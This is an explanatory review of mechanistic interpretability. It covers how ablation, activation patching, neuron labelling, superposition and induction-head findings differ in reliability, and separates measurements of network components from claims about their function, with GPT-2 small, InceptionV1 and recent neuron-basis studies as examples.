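# How reliable are interpretability findings about network components, and the functions assigned to them?

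## Findings about components and claims about their function

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but they don't design these parts by hand. Training sets the network's weights (the numbers inside it), and researchers then look for structure in the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

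A researcher may report a measurement, such as that removing a component changes the network's output, and may also say what the component does or which of the network's abilities it explains. These statements are easy to confuse, but they can differ in reliability, because a measurement can hold up for years while researchers change their minds about what the component does.

### The parts of a transformer

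Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by today's standards.

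At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer $l$ as

$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l$$

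where $a^l$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $f^l$ the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a further matrix (the unembedding) to get the logits. Since every component adds to the same vector, a researcher can ask how much of a final score came from one of them.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Its query and key weights determine how much the current position attends to itself and to each earlier position, in fractions that sum to one. Its value and output weights determine what the head adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. Researchers label them by layer and head, counting from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

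An MLP neuron reads the residual stream at a single position, computes one number (its activation), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream at the same position. Apart from a constant, the MLP block's output is the sum $f = \sum_j z_j w_j$, where $z_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its fixed vector.

Neurons and heads are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but nothing in training forces one job onto each. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons, and heads too, respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a vector of activations $x$ as

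$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ come from a large learned set, and only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are nonzero for any one input. Researchers call these directions features and study them instead of neurons.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaced the attention output of GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time, while the model completed sentences with a name. The model's preference for the right name stayed about the same when the replaced layer was any of layers 1 to 6, but fell notably for layers 0, 7 and 8. A finding about a feature in layer 7 therefore partly describes the SAE as well as the model.

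### Removing and swapping activations

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and measuring what changes. In an invented example, a model must complete a sentence with "Ann" rather than "Tom", and its preference is measured by the logit difference, Ann's logit minus Tom's. Head A contributes 2.0 to that difference, head B 1.5 and head C −0.5, for a total of 3.0. Setting A's output to zero lowers the difference to 1.0, an effect of 2.0. If A's output is instead replaced with its average over many other sentences, and that average contributes 0.8, the difference falls only to 1.8, an effect of 1.2. Both results are correct, but they differ because zeroing removes everything the head writes, while averaging keeps what it writes regardless of the sentence.

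The choice of replacement value matters more in real models than the toy numbers suggest. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares replacement values on name completion in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the most favourable constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places the usual replacements on a single scale, where +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is a neutral value and −1 is the signal it would carry for the opposite answer. Zero, averages and borrowed values all fall somewhere on that scale, usually at points the experimenter has not chosen, so an effect size is hard to interpret without its replacement value.

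Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Let the first prompt be "Ann and Tom left the office, and Tom handed the key to", and let the second read the same except that Ann does the handing. The logit difference (still Ann minus Tom) is +3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. The researcher runs the second prompt but inserts head A's activation from the first, and the difference rises from −3 to −1.2. The patch has restored

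$$\frac{-1.2-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.3$$

or 30% of the gap. In the opposite direction, the researcher inserts A's activation from the second prompt into the first, and the difference slips from 3 to 2.4, a loss of 10% of the gap.

Both results can be correct. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back and corrupting one breaks nothing. If the job needs both heads, restoring one is not enough, but corrupting one breaks the behaviour. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences about Ann and Tom need a name next, so a component that represents "a name comes next" would show no effect,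 however much the model relied on it.

### Three statements about head 9.9

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then name one of them again as the giver, so that the correct completion is the other person's name. Head 9.9 was among the heads they singled out, and people now make at least three different claims about it.

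The most modest claim about head 9.9 is that removing its contribution changes the output. Wang and colleagues replaced what 9.9 writes with what it writes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits directly while holding all the other heads at their original values, and the logit difference dropped by a large amount. This is a component finding, meaning that a part has a measured property or causal effect under stated conditions. To support it, a researcher needs to state the conditions and repeat the measurement. The conditions matter because the result can change with them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of 9.9 and its two closest counterparts, 9.6 and 10.0, with their averages and let the rest of the model respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The claim that removing 9.9 changes the output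 therefore doesn't distinguish the head's large direct contribution from the model's small dependence on the three heads.

The claim that head 9.9 copies names is a role claim, a statement about the operation a component performs. The patching result cannot establish it, because a head that lowered the wrong name's logit would have produced the same drop. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the operation itself. Across the three heads, attention to the correct name averaged 0.59, and the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). They also took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through each head's value and output weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. For each of the three heads, it was more than 95% of the time, compared with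 less than 20% for an average head.

This is good evidence for copying, and somewhat weaker evidence for copying names specifically, since the test used only names as input. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) examined the weights of every head against a list of possible operations. All three heads qualified as name copiers, but they also implemented many other relations between tokens. Another 21 heads qualified as name copiers too, for a total of 24 out of 144. The bar was low, since a head passed if the name itself ranked first for 15% of the names tested, so some of these heads may copy only a minority of names. Even so, the claim that head 9.9 copies names has held up much better than the claims that this is its purpose or that it does nothing else.

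The most ambitious claim is a behavioural explanation, that the model completes such sentences *because* 9.9 copies the right name. This requires evidence about more than the head itself, including what directs its attention to Ann rather than Tom. The parts named in the explanation must be able to do the task without the rest, and the explanation should predict what the model does with sentences that weren't used to develop it. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that preserved 87% of the logit difference when the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages. An explanation based on 9.9 alone would fail, because the model does almost as well with 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 all removed.

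Role claims and behavioural explanations are both functional interpretations, and neither follows from a component finding. A correct description of what a component writes also doesn't establish that the component matters. Ahmad and colleagues searched four language models for neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then measured which of them affected the model's true-or-false verdicts. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. Some of the others had no effect and some pushed against the verdict, although the words they promoted or suppressed were just as easy to interpret.

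### What a name asserts

Wang and colleagues named heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 "Name Mover Heads" based on a hypothesis and on where the heads attend. They ran copying tests afterwards, and the results supported the name. But even before testing, such a label is a claim about what the head does. It specifies an operation (moving) and what the operation applies to (names), so it predicts how the head will behave on untested text, which the label "Head 9.9" does not. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an undated project page on evidence in the field, likewise separates the claim that 9.9 belongs to a circuit from the claim that it is a name mover, and says the second needs its own evidence.

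Labels also get repeated without their original caveats. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) repeats the old roles when it describes one of its test tasks, and lists head 9.9 among those "responsible for identifying and outputting the indirect object". In the original account, earlier heads do most of the identifying, as the rest of that entry acknowledges, so a reader who sees only the label will think 9.9 does more than anyone measured.

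### Levels of description and senses of function

The distinction between describing a component and explaining its function predates language models. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: what problem it solves and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how physical machinery carries the algorithm out. In his example, a cash register adds, using some notation for numbers and a rule for carrying digits, and it does this with gears or circuits. The same algorithm can run on different machinery, and different algorithms can solve the same problem, so someone who knew everything about the gears might still not know why the machine adds rather than multiplies.

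Patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, which is a fact about the model's machinery. Copying names is the head's proposed step in an algorithm. The claim that GPT-2 small solves the problem "find the person who is not the giver" belongs to Marr's top level, where there is the least evidence. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* notes that the model could be solving a broader problem, working out who a text refers to, of which the test sentences are a special case. Patching on the same sentences cannot distinguish the two problems, because both have the same answer there.

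"Function" can also refer either to what a part contributes to a system or to the history that explains why the part is there. In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function by its contribution to some capacity of the system containing it. On his account, the heart's function is to pump if we want to explain circulation, but its thumping would also count as a function if we wanted to explain how a doctor makes a diagnosis with a stethoscope. Larry Wright argued in "Functions" (1973) that a thing has the function of doing Z only if it is there because it does Z. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) developed a related account, based on what a thing's ancestors did that caused them to be copied. On these historical views, the heart's function is to pump and the noise is a by-product, whatever anyone wants to explain.

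Ablation and patching on a finished model provide evidence about a head's function in Cummins's sense, relative to one ability and one set of prompts. They do not show what training selected the head for. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, and quite different text may have shaped the weights of 9.9 during training. Showing that the head exists because it copies names would require evidence from training, for example that copying names lowered the model's prediction error while the head was forming and that this shaped its weights. Researchers sometimes acknowledge the difference. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe in detail what another GPT-2 small head, 10.7, does across ordinary text and show that it improves the model's predictions, but say they do not know why models form such heads.

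### Two ways for a claim to fail

Findings about a component sometimes change with the method used to measure it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reran patching on the name-completion task with two ways of corrupting the prompt, swapping one name for the other or adding random noise to the model's encoding of it. When they scored results by the probability of the right answer, they detected one of the three name movers with the swap and none with noise. With noise, head 0.10 also seemed to harm the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. This apparent harm disappeared with the swap. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the early layers inputs unlike those they normally receive, which would make the harm an artefact of the method. The claim that head 0.10 hurts performance is therefore defensible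 only if it specifies the method used.

In other cases the measurement replicates but its interpretation is wrong or too narrow. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name. They called it a "Negative Name Mover Head" and guessed that it might help the model hedge its predictions. McDougall and colleagues confirmed the effect but described it more broadly. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the text, 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its score, whether or not it is a name. When they removed everything the head does except this operation, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output across ordinary web text. That percentage measures how much of the head's total effect the operation reproduces, but *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* mistakenly treats it as the share of cases in which the head suppresses copying.

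## Recording what makes a neuron respond and what it writes

The simplest way to study a neuron is to record its activation on many texts or images and look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. The recording gives a component finding, that the neuron was highly active on these inputs. A label such as "detects legal language" is a role claim, which also covers inputs that nobody recorded.

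### How a neuron gets a label

The first neurons researchers labelled were in image networks. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces the practice to Network Dissection, a 2017 method that compares the parts of an image where a neuron is active with a mask showing where a known concept appears. It can only find concepts that someone has already listed and marked.

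In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 the passages that activated a neuron most strongly in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

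A poor score doesn't show what is wrong with a label. Suppose a neuron labelled "names of politicians" fires on 1,000 words of a test text, including 190 of the 200 politicians' names in it. The label's recall is 95%, because the neuron fires on nearly all the names, but its precision is only 19%, because most of the words the neuron fires on aren't politicians' names. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing broader than the label, such as politics in general. Much of the current dispute about neurons is over which is more common.

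The choice of test data can also affect which function a neuron appears to have. Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict over 100 properties of text from a few neurons, sometimes just one, in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They warn that if the data for "politician" contain only people's names, a neuron for politicians looks the same as a neuron for anything political. If the data mix politicians' names with random words, a neuron for politicians looks the same as a neuron for people, because random words seldom refer to anyone.

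### Labels that failed on other data

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that a neuron's label can depend on which dataset a researcher uses. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and collected the sentences from several datasets that most strongly activated a given neuron. The top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme that would have made a convincing label, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset had a different theme. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed it partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English, and partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together, which makes the top sentences likely to resemble one another whatever the neuron does.

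The recorded activations were correct in every dataset. The mistake was to take the theme of ten or so sentences for the neuron's role.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether each neuron activated on all the texts that mention the labelled concept and on no others. They also intervened on the neuron to test whether it causally carried the concept through to the model's output. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

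By then many researchers had given up on single neurons. They called a neuron polysemantic if it responded strongly to several unrelated concepts, and they had found such neurons nearly everywhere they looked. The same post on superposition lists earlier cases, including a 2013 study of image networks in which single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. If that is right, labelling neurons one at a time cannot recover the concepts, and researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still assume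 that polysemanticity is widespread and argue that methods which write a label in one pass handle it poorly.

### The cat and car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier and the first network that researchers tried to analyze in this way. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though cats and cars share no known feature.

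Nick Cammarata, who worked on InceptionV1 at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed such a feature in October 2026. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Nobody disputes which pictures excite the neuron, but on this reading it has one trigger rather than two. If he is right, other V-shaped objects should also excite it, and cats without a visible V should not. The label "cats and cars" implies neither prediction. A full account would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

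In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also withdraws an interpretation of a circuit in the same network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector with connections to neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They inferred that the network was storing the car as a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers would recover it, and they used this example to introduce superposition. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination. The connections are still there, but the storage interpretation fails because it depended on later layers reading the combination. Cammarata adds that no one seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

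The last layer of InceptionV1 was the other main evidence for superposition, since almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make the original layer hard to interpret. Cammarata says that the old architecture still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret when retrained, though even its least readable neurons seem to take on related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

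Other work has found image neurons much harder to interpret. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on generating images that excite a chosen unit, includes a pilot on 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly four generated images per neuron shared a concept. The neurons averaged 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, and 28% counted as successes. This figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because the networks and judges were different, but a percentage of "interpretable neurons" means little unless the reader knows how they were tested. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders could split some of the original network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because one broad concept can also be split into narrower ones, and sparse autoencoders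 score well on common measures even when trained on networks with random weights.

### One main job

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. To follow the numbers, it helps to know that neurons in most recent models are gated. If $x$ is the vector a neuron receives, its activation is

$$z = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two learned sets of weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to almost nothing, so $g$ works as a gate and $u$ supplies a value that can have either sign. When $z$ is positive the neuron adds its fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, and when $z$ is negative it subtracts it. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles.

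In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and that another 7% have two related jobs. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting by pole gives a better result than counting by neuron would, because a neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs can count as two poles with one main job each. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would meet that standard in only 81% of neurons.

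Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which can count as one job or several. Another began in training as a detector of the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and regards the result as a single neuron with branches, though someone who saw only the final list of triggers could reasonably call it polysemantic.

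*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, and explicitly allows concepts that no human would find natural. This definition doesn't settle these cases. A V shape, or everything related to the Titanic, may well qualify, and a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things may respond to a single concept that nobody has put into words. But with enough ingenuity, people can find a common theme in almost any list of triggers, so a label needs to predict cases that its author did not see.

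Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attempt this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They trace which earlier neurons drive each activation of a neuron and which later ones use it, rather than asking whether the texts that excite the neuron have a common theme. They then group activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons have one mode, or one with far more causal effect than the others. They say some are genuinely polysemantic.

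Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used them to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, and putting the simulated values in place of the missing ones undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone at all.
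- Models used the descriptions to write texts that excited the neurons more than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

These results are far better than those GPT-4's labels achieved in 2023. The 73% is the most informative, because it measures the effect on the model and requires a description to get the strength of the activation right at each token. The 95% comes from a much easier test. Random text is so unlike the passages that activate most neurons that even a vague label such as "law" could do well. Using near misses instead of random text would make the test harder.

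Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that these extreme activations are also the easiest to describe. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found polysemantic behaviour even in the neurons most closely tied to a concept, but also found that different concepts tended to produce activations in different ranges, with little overlap. A neuron can therefore appear to respond to one concept or to several, depending on where the researcher sets the activation cut-off.

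### What a neuron writes

The evidence so far comes from the inputs that activate a neuron. Its output is a second, simpler source of evidence, because an MLP neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) measures the angle between each neuron's input weights and the vector it writes, across 12 models. Some neurons add more of the direction they detect ("enrichment"), and others reduce it ("depletion"). Enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion. So two neurons could deserve the same label based on their inputs but have opposite effects on the direction they detect.

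*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, since password cracking and the New Testament are unrelated. But in both cases it promotes the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

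The sign matters too. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so what it adds to the stream is its fixed vector reversed, $-w$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $w$ lowers the logit of "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation. At an activation of −2, the neuron contributes

$$(-2)\times(-0.5) = +1.0$$

to John's logit. A researcher who looked up the words that $w$ itself promotes would have read the neuron backwards.

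Shone and Dunlap sampled cases in which a neuron was active and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of them. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons were generally related to the fact.

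The 1% figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts poles and Shone and Dunlap count occasions. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would never add to their 1%, because it cannot do both at once. Their result also doesn't show that the old labels were right. It suggests that researchers were often describing a neuron's inputs when they should have described its output, and that a description of inputs should be checked against the output before anyone calls the neuron uninterpretable. Shone and Dunlap's second part uses neurons selected in this way as detectors and steering tools.

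Even when a neuron's output is readable, researchers have to intervene on the neuron to establish that the model depends on it, as the true-or-false neurons of Ahmad and colleagues showed.

### How many neurons a model needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, intervened on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B while the model chose between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their averages. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

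$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every candidate neuron averaged. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. They also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the score close to 0. With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect.

Earlier studies had found that circuits built from neurons were much larger than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the earlier studies' use of coordinates of the MLP block's output as neurons, since each coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating effects closed the rest of the gap. Arora and colleagues also found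 small groups of neurons for the steps of a longer task, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model needs only a few neurons for ordinary text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

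*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token goes through every neuron. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token.

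| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The studies test different tasks and treat the remaining neurons differently, which is why 200 neurons are enough in one and 286,000 aren't too many in the other. The verb task covers only what makes the model prefer a plural to a singular, and setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever they contribute to every sentence of that kind. Predicting ordinary text to within 2.9% requires all the model's information about grammar, topic and fact at that point, and the zeroed neurons contribute nothing. The model can therefore use a small circuit for one choice and still use a very large number of neurons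 on each token.

The rising number is the more discouraging result for anyone who hopes to read a whole model neuron by neuron. It isn't evidence that any single neuron is hard to read, and inneratom-ai did not test labels in this study.

### Disputed measurements and disputed readings

Some figures that look contradictory describe the same measurement. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert that processes every token, which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. (A shared expert of 512 neurons would give this figure, with 832 neurons kept out of 4,608.) When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12%. All three percentages can be right, and which one to use depends on which neurons one wants to count.

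The same is true of the cat and car neuron, the "do it yourself" neuron and the "John" neuron. Both sides can accept the list of inputs and still disagree about whether it is one thing. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in the news report on Cammarata's essay, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. That is also compatible with 90% of poles being readable, because knowing what each part responds to is very different from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers who tested GPT-4's labels in 2023, called the essay little more than a hunch. Potts's objection is about evidence, so more measurement could answer it, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

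In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting, since a neuron that receives only one kind of token has little chance to respond to another. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the effect of sorting in that model remains an open question.

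The choice of text may matter most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation of a neuron is valuable only if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post has no data, but Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found labels that failed after a much milder change of dataset than any of these. The new descriptions' 95% accuracy against random text doesn't show how well they would do on a jailbreak prompt.

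## Removing induction heads to test what drives in-context learning

Researchers usually label a neuron by the texts that activate it, but they named induction heads after an algorithm. The algorithm predicts that whatever followed a token earlier in the text will follow it again. It works on any tokens, even random ones, so researchers can test directly whether a head carries it out. The heads' contribution to the whole model is much less clear. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether induction heads drive in-context learning, a model's ability to get better at a task using material in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

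### How an induction head works

Suppose a model reads the words "lamp river seven blue lamp". An induction head predicts "river", the word that followed "lamp" before. This takes two heads in different layers, and three steps:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the position before and copies information about the token there. The position of "river" now carries the information that "lamp" came just before it.
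2. At the second "lamp", the induction head attends to the position whose preceding token matches the current one, which is the position of "river".
3. The induction head's value and output weights copy the token at that position, raising the logit of "river".

A one-layer model can't do this. Without an earlier head, the position of "river" holds no information about "lamp", so the second "lamp" has nothing to match.

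Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, and found all three steps of the algorithm in its weights. They then proved that in a simplified version of the model, under idealised training, the weights can change in only 19 ways. Three of these changes grew large during training, one for each step. When training was restricted to those three, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner. For a model this small, the claim about what the head does is about as well supported as such a claim can be.

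In larger models, researchers usually identify induction heads by where they attend. They show the model $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again. If $A_{j,k}$ is the attention from position $j$ to position $k$, the induction score (also called the prefix-matching score) is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

A head's score is its average attention from each token in the second copy of a repeated sequence to the token that followed it in the first copy. In "lamp river seven blue lamp river seven", suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention from the second "lamp" on the first "river", 0.8 from the second "river" on the first "seven", and 0.7 from the second "seven" on "blue". Its score is the average of these three values, 0.8.

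The score measures matching but not copying, and a head could attend to the right token and then lower its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires an induction head to both match and copy. This definition still doesn't specify the steps inside the model. The paper reports signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous "lamp" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it.

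In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much of the heads' effect the simple algorithm accounts for. Scherlis replaced each head's attention in two-layer models with an idealised version. This avoided 99% of the damage from removing the previous-token head and about 65% of the damage from removing the induction head. Letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens raised the induction head's figure to about 75%. The description of the induction head was correct, but even with this addition it left out about a quarter of what the head contributed.

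### The original case

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might supply most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 tests that each removed a single head. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict later tokens better, so a larger drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th means more in-context learning.

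In a short window early in training, the drop grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability, on a geometric average, at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models didn't develop induction heads and showed little drop.

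To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and in the modified models each key was a blend of two neighbours:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend gives every position the information that a previous-token head would normally supply, so a single layer can form an induction head. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

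Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the drop in loss depended on the induction heads. A full set of ablations took too much compute to run on the large models, so the evidence there came from timing, resemblance to the small models, and examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lists such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether a line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing.

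Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

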